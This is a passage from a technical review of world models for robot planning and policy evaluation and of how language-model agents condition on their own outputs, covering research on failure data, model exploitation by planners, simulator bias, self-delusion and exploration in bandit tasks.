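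The test favoured the altered demonstrations because all 484 test failures came from the same six types of alteration. A test on naturally occurring failures might have shown a smaller difference. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the two sets differed in the kinds and timing of their failures, so the shared beginnings may not fully explain the difference in results.

Failure data can also harm a model that both chooses actions and predicts their results. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, training on failed grasps reduced the number of drawers the robot opened from 28 out of 30 to 17. When the researchers trained the model to predict only the outcomes of failed sequences, not the actions, the robot opened 20 drawers, and its success with double doors recovered from 23 to 30 out of 30. At least part of the damage therefore came from imitating the failures. However, removing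 the imitation also made the model less responsive to changes in its actions on these tasks.

### Judging plausibility without running the action

Carrying out thousands of bad actions on a real robot is slow and can break things. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the end point of a recorded arm movement, calculating the joint positions for the new path, and having the world model generate a video of the result. People then judge whether the video looks physically possible. They don't know what would really have happened, but they can still recognize errors such as a cup rising beside an empty gripper.

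People labelled such defects in about 45,000 generated videos. The researchers trained a vision-language model to predict these labels, then used its scores as rewards for training the video generator. They tested the resulting system, DreamTrue, on 160 altered movements, with three people judging each video. The number of videos with an implausible interaction between robot and object fell from 77 (48.12%) to 10 (6.25%). A rival system, GE-Sim 2.0, had 12 such videos, so DreamTrue's lead is negligible.

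The untreated generator was good at moving the robot's arm along the requested path, and better than all the other systems tested. Its errors were in what happened to the objects. Checking only whether the arm followed its commands would therefore not have revealed the problem, even though the arm is the part of the video that depends most directly on the action.

A plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. Whether a weak grip holds a full cup depends on forces a camera can't see, and videos of the cup rising and of it slipping may both look natural. The labels don't identify which outcome the action would have caused. Li and colleagues note that the method may also reward physically wrong interactions when part of the scene is hidden. They did test some consequences of actions in simulation, using 240 action sequences from four robot policies. The average error in a policy's estimated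 success rate was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for a baseline model, which tended to show failed grasps as successes.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, instead create failures in a conventional physics simulator and use them to improve a learned model's predictions about real robots. They replay a successful grasp with the arm slightly displaced, and the simulator computes the outcome from contact and gravity. These failures make up 10% of the data used in the final adaptation to a real robot. The learned model then serves as a test environment for a fixed policy. The policy receives generated images and robot positions, chooses its next actions, and receives the model's prediction of what follows.

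Across three policies and four tasks, success rates in Wang and colleagues' generated world had a correlation of 0.95 with those on real robots. Without the simulated failures, the correlation was 0.93, which is not a meaningful difference for 12 points. The failures had a clearer effect on the estimates for weak policies, where they reduced the largest overestimates but did not eliminate them. According to the fitted lines, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time on real robots would appear to succeed 26% of the time without the failures and 19% with them. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would appear to succeed 87% of the time without the failures and 84% with them.

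### Running the same moment twice

CureWM's usual loss treats each recording separately, so the model has to find the contrast between a good and a bad action by itself. *Do-JEPA*, from September 2026, trains on the contrast directly. It saves the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and runs the simulator forward twice from that state, once with an action a and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action.

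The model predicts compressed descriptions of images, written z, instead of the images themselves. If zᵃ and z⁰ describe the futures with the action and with the reference, and ẑᵃ and ẑ⁰ are the model's predictions, the added penalty is

effect loss = ‖(ẑᵃ − ẑ⁰) − (zᵃ − z⁰)‖²

Effect loss can distinguish between models that have the same prediction error. In an invented example, a block ends up at position 10 if a robot pushes it and at position 7 if it does not, so the push moves it by 3. One model predicts 11 and 8, and another predicts 11 and 6. Both models are off by 1 in each case, so their prediction errors are equal. But the first model correctly predicts that the push moves the block by 3, so its effect loss is 0. The second predicts 5, so its effect loss is 4.

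Running the simulator twice also produces more data, which could explain an improvement. The researchers therefore trained a control model on the same pairs of futures, as ordinary examples, without the effect loss. They fine-tuned an existing model on 10,000 pairs from a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. The effect loss reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% relative to the control, and ordinary prediction also improved.

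The gain depended on the training actions. On new pairs with a different mix of actions, where the block moved in only 6.5% of cases, the overall error in predicted effects was 11.2% lower. But when the block did move, the predicted movement was about 3% less accurate than the control's. When the researchers trained and tested on natural sequences of expert actions, the error in the block's predicted movement fell by 13.5%. Engineers using the method would therefore have to choose training actions similar to those a planner will evaluate.

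In a second simulation, a robot finger pushed a block whose mass and friction changed between training and testing. Training a model from scratch with the effect loss made its predicted effects about 20% more accurate, but its ordinary predictions more than 50% less accurate. Adding the effect loss only in a short final stage avoided this drop in accuracy and still reduced the error in predicted effects by 13%.

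A model can predict the effects of an action correctly without identifying where the action first takes effect. In a small artificial system, each action struck one of four objects, and three irrelevant variables changed along with the action in the training data. The researchers required the model to route every action through a single variable, and in every test case it used an irrelevant one. The effect loss did not correct this, because later steps in the network could carry the effect to the right object. The researchers then trained the model on which object responded first in each pair of runs, and it identified the right object in 99.95% of cases. This method works only if the observations come fast enough to separate the first response from later ones.

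The main obstacle is that the method needs a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. A real robot cannot return a cup to exactly the same position and friction, so differences between two real attempts reflect chance as well as the effect of the action. The method also needs a known reference action and two runs for every pair. It has not yet produced better plans. When the researchers added paired training to an existing planner, its success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original's.

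### Actions inferred from video

Some developers train models on video without recorded actions by inferring latent actions, which are short codes that summarise what changed between one frame and the next. One network looks at both frames and produces the code. Another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code is too small to hold the whole image, so developers hope it will describe what the person or robot did. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* places latent actions among the techniques that followed UniPi, a system that generates a video of a task and then works out the robot's actions from it.

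Because the network's input includes the result, the code it produces may describe the result instead of the action. Suppose 100 clips show a hand closing around a wet cup in the same way. The cup rises in 80 and slips in 20. A code that records whether the cup rises predicts the later frame better than one that records only the closing hand. Given the code for "rises", the model predicts a lifted cup with certainty and is right for every clip with that code.

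A planner with the goal of lifting the cup will choose this code and assign the plan a success probability of 1. The robot must then turn the code into a motor command, and the only matching command is to close the hand, which works 80% of the time. As in return conditioning, the planner has selected a lucky outcome as if it were an action. Dichotomy of Control rules out such codes, but its constraint cannot be checked on video alone, because video does not record the action.

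A smaller code can store less information about chance outcomes, but it may also lose details that matter, such as how firmly a hand grips. Engineers can record the real commands for some of the clips and learn how they correspond to the codes. This helps if the codes describe actions, but a code that describes a lucky result can't be translated into a command that guarantees that result.

Human video may still teach a model a lot about how objects behave. Li and colleagues' comparison included DreamDojo, a robot world model that draws on a large collection of human video. When the movements were altered, DreamDojo showed implausible interactions in 16% of its predictions, compared with about half for two other systems. But it followed the requested movements least accurately of the systems tested. The systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that human video caused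 either result.

A fair test of a latent-action model must start with a motor command, because a robot can execute a command but not a code. The tester translates the command into a code without looking at the outcome, records the model's prediction, and then carries out the command. For the wet cup, a good model would predict a lift about 80% of the time.

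## Why accurate prediction does not ensure good plans

A planner can choose badly even when nothing is hidden and the agent collected all the data itself. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes one cause, which it calls objective mismatch. Engineers train the model to maximize the probability of the recorded next states, but the planner uses it to find the actions with the highest reward. Because the training loss contains no information about which states matter for reward, a model can assign higher probability to the recorded states and still lead the planner to actions that earn less reward.

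"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" (Lambert et al., 2020) tested 1,000 trained models of a cart that must balance a pole and 2,400 of the running robot HalfCheetah. It compared each model's accuracy in predicting the next state with the reward a planner earned using that model, averaged over ten trials. When accuracy was measured on expert recordings, the more accurate models tended to earn more reward, with a wide scatter. There was no clear trend when accuracy was measured on data covering the whole range of possible states.

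They then took a cart model that the planner had used to earn a reward of 176, close to an expert's score, and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. They altered only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy on held-out data from the agent's own trials rose slightly. This deliberate search shows that an accurate model can lead to poor plans, but it doesn't show that training often produces such models. The scatter among the ordinary models is better evidence of how much the mismatch matters in practice.

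Lambert and colleagues also tried giving more weight to training examples near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Data too close to the path made control worse, because the planner's randomness led the cart into states the model had not learned. Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, which *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts into categories.

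### Being right where values depend on it

An invented example shows how a worse predictor can lead to a better plan. A car can take a main road, which is worth 9.5 for certain, or a shortcut. The shortcut ends in North Street, South Street or a collision.

| Result of the shortcut | Value | True probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| South Street | 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
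| Collision | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Expected value | | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Average log-loss | | 0.90 | 1.68 | 0.99 |

Model B has nearly the lowest possible log-loss, but it underestimates the risk of a collision, so the car takes the shortcut. Model A's predictions mix up the two streets, but this doesn't affect the value, and the car correctly stays on the main road.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this idea exact. Many planners work by repeating a calculation called a Bellman update:

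(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

Here v assigns a value to each state, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. The average is over the actions that policy π takes in state s and their results. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will behave the same with either model.

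Model A is equivalent to the true model only for value functions that give the two streets the same value. If the driver's destination changes and South Street is now worth 4, the shortcut's true value is 7.2, but Model A estimates 4.2 and Model B estimates 7.5. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as policies and value functions are added. With S states, A actions, m independent policies and k independent value functions, the transition probabilities have at most S(SA − mk) degrees of freedom. Once the chosen policies and value functions cover all possible ones, only the true model remains.

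They also prove that minimising log-loss can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one, because it produces a compromise across all possible uses. In their experiments, on two small grid games and the balancing cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained on log-loss, especially when the model had little capacity. They argue that the same principle partly explains the success of the planning system MuZero, whose model learns to predict values and policies rather than board positions.

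The principle applies only if engineers know which policies the planner will evaluate. A planner that searches widely will evaluate some that no one anticipated.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner can choose between one familiar plan, whose value is known to be exactly 60, and some unfamiliar plans, each worth 40. The model's estimates for the unfamiliar plans are correct on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate.

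| Unfamiliar plans searched | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that the planner leaves the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 55 | 21% |
| 100 | 65 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 72 | over 99.9% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but a wider search makes it more likely that the model greatly overestimates some plan, and the planner selects that plan. After a search of 1,000 plans, the selected plan has a predicted score of about 72 and an actual score of 40. The planner favours actions that the model happens to overestimate, much as return conditioning favours actions that happened to turn out well in the log.

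A planner tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates, which is called model exploitation. Yu and colleagues point out that better average accuracy does not prevent it, because the optimiser picks the points where the model fails. Real errors can also be worse than those in the table, because they are often largest for actions that are rare in the data, and because a policy trained for millions of steps inside a model searches far more than 1,000 plans.

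### Planning for the worst

One defence is to lower the estimates that are least certain. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2020 that did this. Researchers often estimated uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differed. MOPO subtracted a penalty from the reward where uncertainty was high. MOReL ended the simulated episode once uncertainty crossed a threshold, so a policy could gain nothing by continuing.

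In the example, subtracting two standard deviations, or 20 points, from every unfamiliar plan reduces the chance of a wrong choice among 1,000 plans from near certainty to about 3%. However, the planner also rejects good unfamiliar plans. It would choose a single unfamiliar plan with a true value of 70 only 16% of the time, compared with 84% without the penalty. The method also fails if all the models make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

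Tseng and colleagues use a single network to detect unreliable predictions. The network generates video from a robot's actions and can also infer actions from video. If the actions it infers from its generated video differ too much from the commanded ones, the program stops the episode. They use this rule to test policies rather than to train them. Without it, the correlation between predicted and real success rates fell from 0.929 to 0.871.

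*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for bad outcomes directly. Dropping an open bag from high above a table may spill its contents, but a few generated videos may show no spill. In the video models used, the initial random noise determines which future the model generates. The program adjusts this noise until a vision-language model judges that the video shows a named event, such as "the coffee beans spill". It also keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise so that the video remains plausible. With this search, the system detected 94% of high-impact outcomes, such as task failures, up from 54%. Using it to avoid risky actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. But the search can find only failures that the model's own distribution contains, so it offers little protection if the model has learned that every grasp succeeds.

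### Errors that accumulate

A model can also predict each step well but a long sequence badly. Suppose its prediction of a cup's position is off by 1 millimetre, and the error grows by 5% each time the model continues from its own prediction. After 100 steps, the error is about 13 centimetres, enough for the gripper to miss the cup. Researchers call this compounding error. If the model received the real position at every step, the error would stay near 1 millimetre. Yu and colleagues note that many world models look strong when they continue recorded histories but become much worse in a closed loop.

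A policy that reacts to the generated images can worsen their drift or reduce its effect. It may respond to a distorted image with an action unlike any in the training data, or it may correct for the drift. Tseng and colleagues tested policies that clear a table, either by giving the model the real robot's recorded actions or by letting the policy choose new actions in response to the generated images. On the task the model was trained on, the correlation with real success was 0.959 with the recorded actions and 0.984 with the reacting policy. On a variant that swapped the destinations for utensils and rubbish, it was 0.962 with the recorded actions but only 0.870 with the reacting policy. Correction therefore seems to help on tasks the model was trained on.

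Each of these episodes lasted at most 20 seconds. Tseng and colleagues expect more drift and poorer images over much longer tasks.

### Agents trained inside a learned model

Dreamer 4 shows that good control is possible despite these problems. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports 1,000 test episodes of *Minecraft*, each an hour long and in a new random world. The agent, which had learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play, made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent trained to imitate the same recordings, starting from a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's predecessor, which could practise in the real game, found diamonds in every training run, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Learning without practice in the real game is possible on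 this task but still much less reliable.

Several design choices protected Dreamer 4 from the failures described above:

- Half of its later training examples showed players completing a task. The designers used these to train the policy but not the predictions of what happens next, "to avoid optimistic generations".
- The network's predictions of the future could depend on the agent's actions but not on its current task. Otherwise the model might have learned that players who are trying to get iron tend to get it.
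- While the policy practised inside the model, a penalty discouraged it from moving far from the behaviour in the recordings. This limits how far the policy can search for the model's mistakes.
- The model predicted each clean frame directly, because an alternative method produced small errors that built up in long videos. It also received slightly blurred versions of earlier frames, which made it less sensitive to its own imperfections.

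The designers also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to fill in the rest of the wall, as a predictor of typical play would, whereas Dreamer 4 generated only what the player built. However, Dreamer 4 has a memory of just 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

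With mouse and keyboard commands for only 100 hours of this video, Dreamer 4 gained at least 85% of the benefit that the full set of commands gave, on two measures of image accuracy. In another test, it received commands for only one of the game's three dimensions and achieved at least 76% of the possible gain in the other two, which it had seen only in video without commands. *Minecraft* uses the same controls everywhere, which probably makes this easier than learning a robot's actions from videos of people.

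### Ranking robot policies in generated video

Testing a robot policy takes hardware, staff and time to reset each scene, so developers increasingly run policies inside video models instead. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) surveys this use, along with the models' tendency to make objects appear, vanish or deform. Testing policies this way demands less of the model than planning does, because the developer only needs to compare a few existing policies, none of which has had a chance to adapt to the model's errors.

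In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. Given the first images from four cameras and the robot's intended poses, the model generates what the cameras would see next. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and success rates in the simulator rose and fell with the real ones but were consistently lower.

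The team also tested the best policy with altered backgrounds, with unfamiliar toys on the table and with new objects to pick up. They measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. The violation for each policy or condition is the largest real difference in success rate between it and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and the MMRV is the average of these violations. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and the MMRV is about 0.07. Across the altered conditions, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, although a correlation over so few points is weak evidence.

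Generated scenes also revealed dangerous behaviour. In the videos, the policy touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The team reproduced both failures on a real robot, using props. A simulator used to find possible failures does not need to predict accurately how often they happen, because engineers can check each one.

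Later papers report even closer agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six general-purpose policies over 90 matched sessions each and reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. Its model receives the first image and the policy's whole action sequence, so the policy never reacts to generated images. Tseng and colleagues did let the policies react to generated images, and obtained a correlation of 0.929 and an MMRV of 0.119 across seven policies and both versions of the table-clearing task, after training on 381 hours of recordings from a single scene.

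In all these successes, the developers adapted large video models to robot data, started the real and generated episodes from matching scenes, and mostly kept the tasks short. Episodes in the Veo study lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The Gemini Robotics Team describes contact with small objects as a remaining weakness and gives an example in which a new object appears while the gripper is handling another.

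### A high correlation with a large error

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes the correlation between predicted and real success rates its central measure of a simulator. But correlation ignores any error that shifts all the predictions equally or stretches them by a constant factor. Take five policies and a simulator that halves each real success rate and adds 45 percentage points:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Overestimate |
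|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| C | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| D | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| E | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0. A developer could safely use this simulator to pick the best of the five policies, but not to decide whether policy A works well enough to use.

Existing world models show the same pattern in a milder form. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026), success in the video model had a correlation of 0.982 with success in a standard simulator but was consistently higher. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two video models overestimated success most for the weakest policies. Li and colleagues found the same in the baseline they compared with DreamTrue. The baseline's fitted line gives a success rate of about 9% to a policy that never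 succeeds. The optimism bias that Yang and colleagues measured would produce this pattern, because weak policies fail more often and the model therefore has more failures to mispredict as successes.

Because the simulator shrinks the differences between policies, its ranking is also less reliable when tests are few. In the table, policies B and C differ by 20 points in reality and by 10 in the simulator. With 50 episodes each, chance would put B ahead of C in roughly one comparison in 50 on the real robot, but in one in seven in the simulator. Running more generated episodes, which are easier to run than real ones, solves that problem but leaves the bias unchanged.

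A bias in the simulator is harmless only while it affects all the policies alike. Suppose a developer trains a sixth policy inside the simulator. It may learn to close the gripper beside a cup in a way that the model always predicts will lift the cup, and so succeed 95% of the time in the simulator but only 20% in reality. The correlation over the first five policies would not reveal this problem, because none of them behaved that way.

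### What would show that a model is fit for control

Yu and colleagues arrange the possible evidence on a ladder of eight levels. The higher levels bear more directly on decisions.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the video look real? | Image-quality scores, human preference |
| L1: logged-future prediction | Does it match recordings kept out of training? | Error in pixels or image features |
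| L2: semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Ratings by vision-language models |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does it obey physics? | Checks of contact, depth and permanence |
| L4: action controllability | Does a different action have the right effect? | Several actions tried from the same state |
| L5: outcome fidelity | Does the model predict success and reward? | Accuracy and calibration of predicted success |
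| L6: policy ranking | Does it rank fixed policies correctly? | Correlation, MMRV |
| L7: policy improvement | Do decisions get better when an agent uses it? | Real success of plans or policies made with the model |

The first four levels concern the generated video, and L4 is the lowest level that tests interventional prediction. A model doesn't have to pass every level in order, since one that predicts compressed states and generates no images can still plan well. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks, WorldArena and RoboWM-Bench, in which the models that generated the best video were not reliably the most useful.

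Their survey covers about forty works on models for training or testing policies, or for generating robot data and plans. The most common evidence was L1 together with final success at L7, and many works reported only that pair. Final success is what matters in the end, but it also depends on the reward model, the optimiser and the data, so it does not show how much the world model contributed. About a dozen works tested the ranking of fixed policies. Essentially none measured what Yu and colleagues call the exploitability gap:

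gap = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

The gap Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is the return the model predicts for π̂, a policy optimised inside it, minus the return the policy actually earns. If the model predicts 90% success and the robot achieves 60%, the gap is 30 points. The model may still have been useful. If the robot succeeded 50% of the time before, the policy has improved by 10 points. Conversely, a very pessimistic model can have no gap and produce no improvement. An evaluation therefore needs to report both the gap and the improvement.

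Better prediction does not guarantee better choices of action. CureWM made a robot model better at telling failures from successes, but Xu and colleagues found no statistically established benefit when the robot used the repaired model to choose the best of several candidate actions. Alzayer and colleagues did find a benefit when a policy proposed ten action sequences, their video model generated the result of each, and a vision-language model picked one. Success improved across a range of tasks and rose with the number of candidates. However, all ten candidates came from a policy trained to do the task, which limited the search's room to exploit errors in the model, so the benefit may not hold with 10,000 candidates.

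Yu and colleagues suggest a minimum set of tests for developers with a real robot and little time. Developers would first try several actions from matching starting positions on a few tasks and compare the effects with the model's predictions. They would then run three to five policies of clearly different strength both on the robot and in the model. Finally, they would use the optimiser to choose the plans that the model scores highest and run them on the robot.

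## Language models that act

A language model writes one token at a time, adding each token to the text it uses to predict the next. Most of its training text came from people who knew things they did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell" at random. In the training text, people who named an author had usually seen the paper, so the name was good evidence. The model treats its own guess as equally good evidence when it predicts later tokens, so it goes on writing as if Maxwell were the author.

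### Four words

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to four words. A user supplies the first and third, the model supplies the second, and the model must then predict the fourth. Let θ again stand for what the authors of the training text knew. If one informed author had written the first three words, Bayes' rule would give

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

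But the model wrote x₂ without knowing θ, so the correct calculation drops P(x₂ | θ, x₁):

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

The second word still appears in the last factor, because the user's third word may be a reply to it.

Suppose a canteen serves tacos or burgers each day, with equal probability. The training text comes from its staff, who name the right dish 90% of the time. A user types "lunch", which gives no clue to the dish. The model adds "burgers", and the user, who has seen the menu, types "spicy". People type "spicy" 60% of the time on taco days and 30% on burger days, regardless of the preceding text.

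| Who wrote "burgers" | Weight of tacos | Weight of burgers | Belief in burgers | Chance that the next word is "burgers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen staff | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.030 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.135 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The model | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

A model trained only on the staff's text uses the upper row even when it wrote "burgers" itself. It will probably write "burgers" again, although tacos are now twice as likely.

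Chat systems label each message with its author, so a network could in principle learn to treat its own words differently from the user's. To learn this, it would have to train on each word both as its own and as the user's, as Ortega and colleagues point out. The two rows of the table would also be much closer if the user had typed "tacos" instead of "spicy".

### Predicting the later moves of a weaker player

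Douglas and colleagues call self-delusion "auto-suggestive delusion" and describe a related problem, predictor-policy incoherence. A model with this problem chooses its current action as if a typical author of the training data, rather than the model itself, would choose the later ones.

In their example, a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. In 800 games of random play, about 400 start with a heart, and 200 of those win. The other 400 start with a diamond, but only 100 continue with two more diamonds and win. Two thirds of the winning games therefore start with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

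This is a mistake. All the recorded wins that began with a diamond continued with diamonds, so the model would have done the same and won every game it started that way. It wins two thirds of its games but could have won them all. The model correctly predicts how well random players do after a diamond, but its own later play is better than theirs.

Training the model on its own winning games corrects the mistake. A diamond start always wins when the model plays, so it becomes more common in the training data. After one round the model starts with each card equally often, and each further round doubles the odds of a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to an optimal policy if the first policy has some chance of taking each action. Brun and Sun later reached a similar result for repeated success conditioning. The same mistake could make a language model less likely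 to use a good but difficult approach because most authors in the training text failed to complete it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason language models need careful prompting to perform well.

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small transformers. In one game, the player flips 15 switches, one at a time, to match a secret code that opens a lock. The first ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, but the last five vary, and only the experts in the training data know them. The model learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches, and it predicted the same for its own flips. The researchers measured the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true chance. The gap was 1.39, the score of a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. Training the model on its own games, with failures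 labelled as such, reduced the gap to 0.18.

However, the model's actual success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training corrected its predictions about the lock but didn't make the model much better at opening it. The expert recordings were still valuable, since a model that learned only from random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

In noughts and crosses, a model conditioned on winning played against a random opponent. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. Neither experiment used a language model.

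### Earlier errors in the context

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model makes more mistakes after it has already made some. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the open models in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

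A longer context alone could cause this. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what fraction were wrong. They then measured whether the model correctly added the next number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the fraction of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were less affected by long contexts but were still vulnerable to errors in them.

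It differs from the canteen example because the model can see the whole dictionary, so only the kind of author is hidden. Suppose half of all authors make a mistake in 1% of their answers and half in 20%. After ten correct answers by an unknown author, the chance of a mistake in the next answer is about 3%. If one of the ten was wrong, the chance is about 15%. A good predictor of human text should make this inference. When the model is writing, the same inference makes it imitate a careless author, even though it has all the information it needs to answer correctly.

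On this account, self-conditioning is related to self-delusion, but the false belief is about the author rather than the world. A simpler explanation is that the model copies the pattern of earlier answers, as it does when a prompt contains worked examples. Sinha and colleagues note that both behaviours come from choosing the most likely continuation. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training a model on text in which errors occur at random, so that one error does not make another more likely. This would remove any inference about the author but leave a tendency to copy.

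Showing the model only its most recent turns reduced the effect. Asking it to check its earlier answers worked less well, because the checks used up the context and contained mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. The system also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when reasoning about a new one.

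The team also read published annotations of failed runs by agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a shopping task, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These figures are rough because the team looked for repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it cannot find a better action.

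### Language models playing bandits

Self-delusion should make a model settle too early on an action it happened to choose, and language models often do explore too little. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on ten-armed bandits for 50 rounds. When they reasoned in writing, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without this reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after the first ten rounds.

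The smallest model had the strongest tendency to repeat the most frequent action, which could be either self-delusion or plain copying. After many repetitions of an arm, it chose that arm 96% of the time. The largest model chose the most frequent arm only 14% of the time and became less certain of its choice as the repetitions increased, the opposite of what self-delusion would cause. Its main fault was staying with the best arm it had already tried.

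Another test makes a false belief an even less likely cause, because the largest model usually chose the wrong action even after calculating the right one. The researchers prompted it to use UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with a larger bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The model identified the arm with the highest score in 87% of its calculations. When its calculation was correct, it chose the arm that UCB recommended only 21% of the time and the best arm among those already tried 58% of the time.

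Training the smallest model to imitate 32,000 recorded UCB games brought its performance close to UCB's. Imitation is safe here, as in Algorithm Distillation, because UCB uses only information that the imitator also has.

More recent experiments point to other causes of poor exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) changed only the names of the arms. They measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best arm, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst). In a plain three-armed bandit without noise, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16 with meaningless names, compared with 0.15 for UCB. When the best arm was named "Lowest" and the worst was named "Highest", the model's regret rose to 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected, with a regret of 0.27. OLMo-3.1-32B explored poorly in some settings even with meaningless names.

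The prompts in these tests summarised the past as average rewards, so they did not include a long series of the model's own choices that it could mistake for evidence. Its false expectations came from the names. Models also explored much more when the rewards were negative, perhaps because a negative number looks like a bad result regardless of the rewards for the alternatives.

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidate proteins and a budget of 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement could test a new candidate or repeat an old one. In an artificial version of the task, with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, repeats made up between 75% and 94% of the measurements by Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share was 44% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 24% and 38% for two simple scripted strategies.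 All five models ended with a worse candidate than either script found.

Karim and Keon, of the company Xstendyl, then tested possible explanations for the excessive repeats. Neither a summary of past readings nor a description of how the candidates' values depend on their letters changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three models. This suggests that the models repeated measurements because they could not come up with promising new candidates. The simulator rejected most new candidates as unworkable. Self-delusion would not explain why a list of names helped, or why Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and often relied on a single lucky reading.

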